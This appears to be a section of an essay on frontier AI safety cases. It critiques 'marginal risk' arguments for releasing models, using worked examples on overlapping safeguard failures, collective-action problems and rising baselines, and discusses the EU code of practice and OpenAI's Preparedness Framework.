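The July 2025 version of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what the reviewers want. Developers who sign it agree to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. They also agree to update their report on the model if something materially undermines those reasons, which could include an outside change. For their most capable models, they promise an update at least every six months, but they can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools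 have not changed. The routine update is therefore not required when only the environment has changed, so developers have to notice that change in some other way.

Companies that build products on these models have even less information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that they would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but developers do not currently supply one. Without it, a company cannot tell which outside changes would undermine the developer's claims.

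### Does one more release add little risk?

Clymer and colleagues measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds compared with a world without it. This approach is appealing because a developer should not be blamed for harm that would have happened anyway. But it can show only that a system is no worse than the baseline it is compared with. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that nobody may ever have certified that baseline as safe, which weakens the argument.

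A developer can be wrong to justify releasing a model on the grounds that rivals already offer the same ability. The rivals' models may not have the same ability, and people who could not misuse the developer's model might not misuse a rival's instead. Even if both assumptions hold, the release could still add more than minimal harm, and a release that adds almost no harm could still be unacceptable.

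Rivals may not really offer the same ability, since two models with equal test scores can differ in price, ease of use and safeguards. Timing also matters. If rivals are six months behind, holding back a model that finds software flaws gives maintainers six months to make repairs. That is enough to fix nearly all the flaws on today's list if repairs take two weeks on average, but if they take a year on average, about 61% will still be open.

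An extra model gives attackers another chance, even if its abilities are identical to those of existing models. Suppose each model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, every attacker tries every model, and success with one model is independent of success with another.

| Models available | Attackers who get help from at least one | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
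| 2 | 19% | 9 points |
| 5 | 41% | 7 points |
| 10 | 65% | 4 points |

The second release does almost as much damage as the first. In reality, safeguards probably share weaknesses, so attackers who defeat one can often defeat the others, and later releases would add less damage. If a model with no safeguards is already free to download, later releases may add almost none. A developer who relies on the argument needs evidence about how much the safeguards' weaknesses overlap, as well as about rivals' abilities.

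The last step, from "adds little" to "is acceptable", fails when many developers reason in the same way. Suppose ten companies offer equally dangerous models without effective safeguards, and attackers do $100 million of damage a year if at least one is available. Each company can correctly calculate that its marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would prevent no harm, even though withdrawing all ten would prevent the full $100 million of damage.

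The baseline can also rise with each release. A limit might allow each release to add up to $10 million of harm compared with the situation just before it. Ten releases in a row that each add $9 million would then all pass, even though together they add $90 million. As with small changes that never trigger a review, the remedy is to measure every release against the same starting point.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions help, but the third still depends on OpenAI's judgement of how much risk the adjustment would add. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release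 could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

Marginal risk is still useful for deciding whether withdrawing one model would help. Judging whether the situation is acceptable also requires an estimate of the total harm from all models. A single developer cannot estimate this well because it does not know how often attackers succeed with its rivals' models, and it cannot limit the total just by withholding its own models. A regulator could collect those figures and set one limit for all developers. Without a regulator, each developer could promise to withhold models if the others do, so that one company's restraint would affect what the others release.
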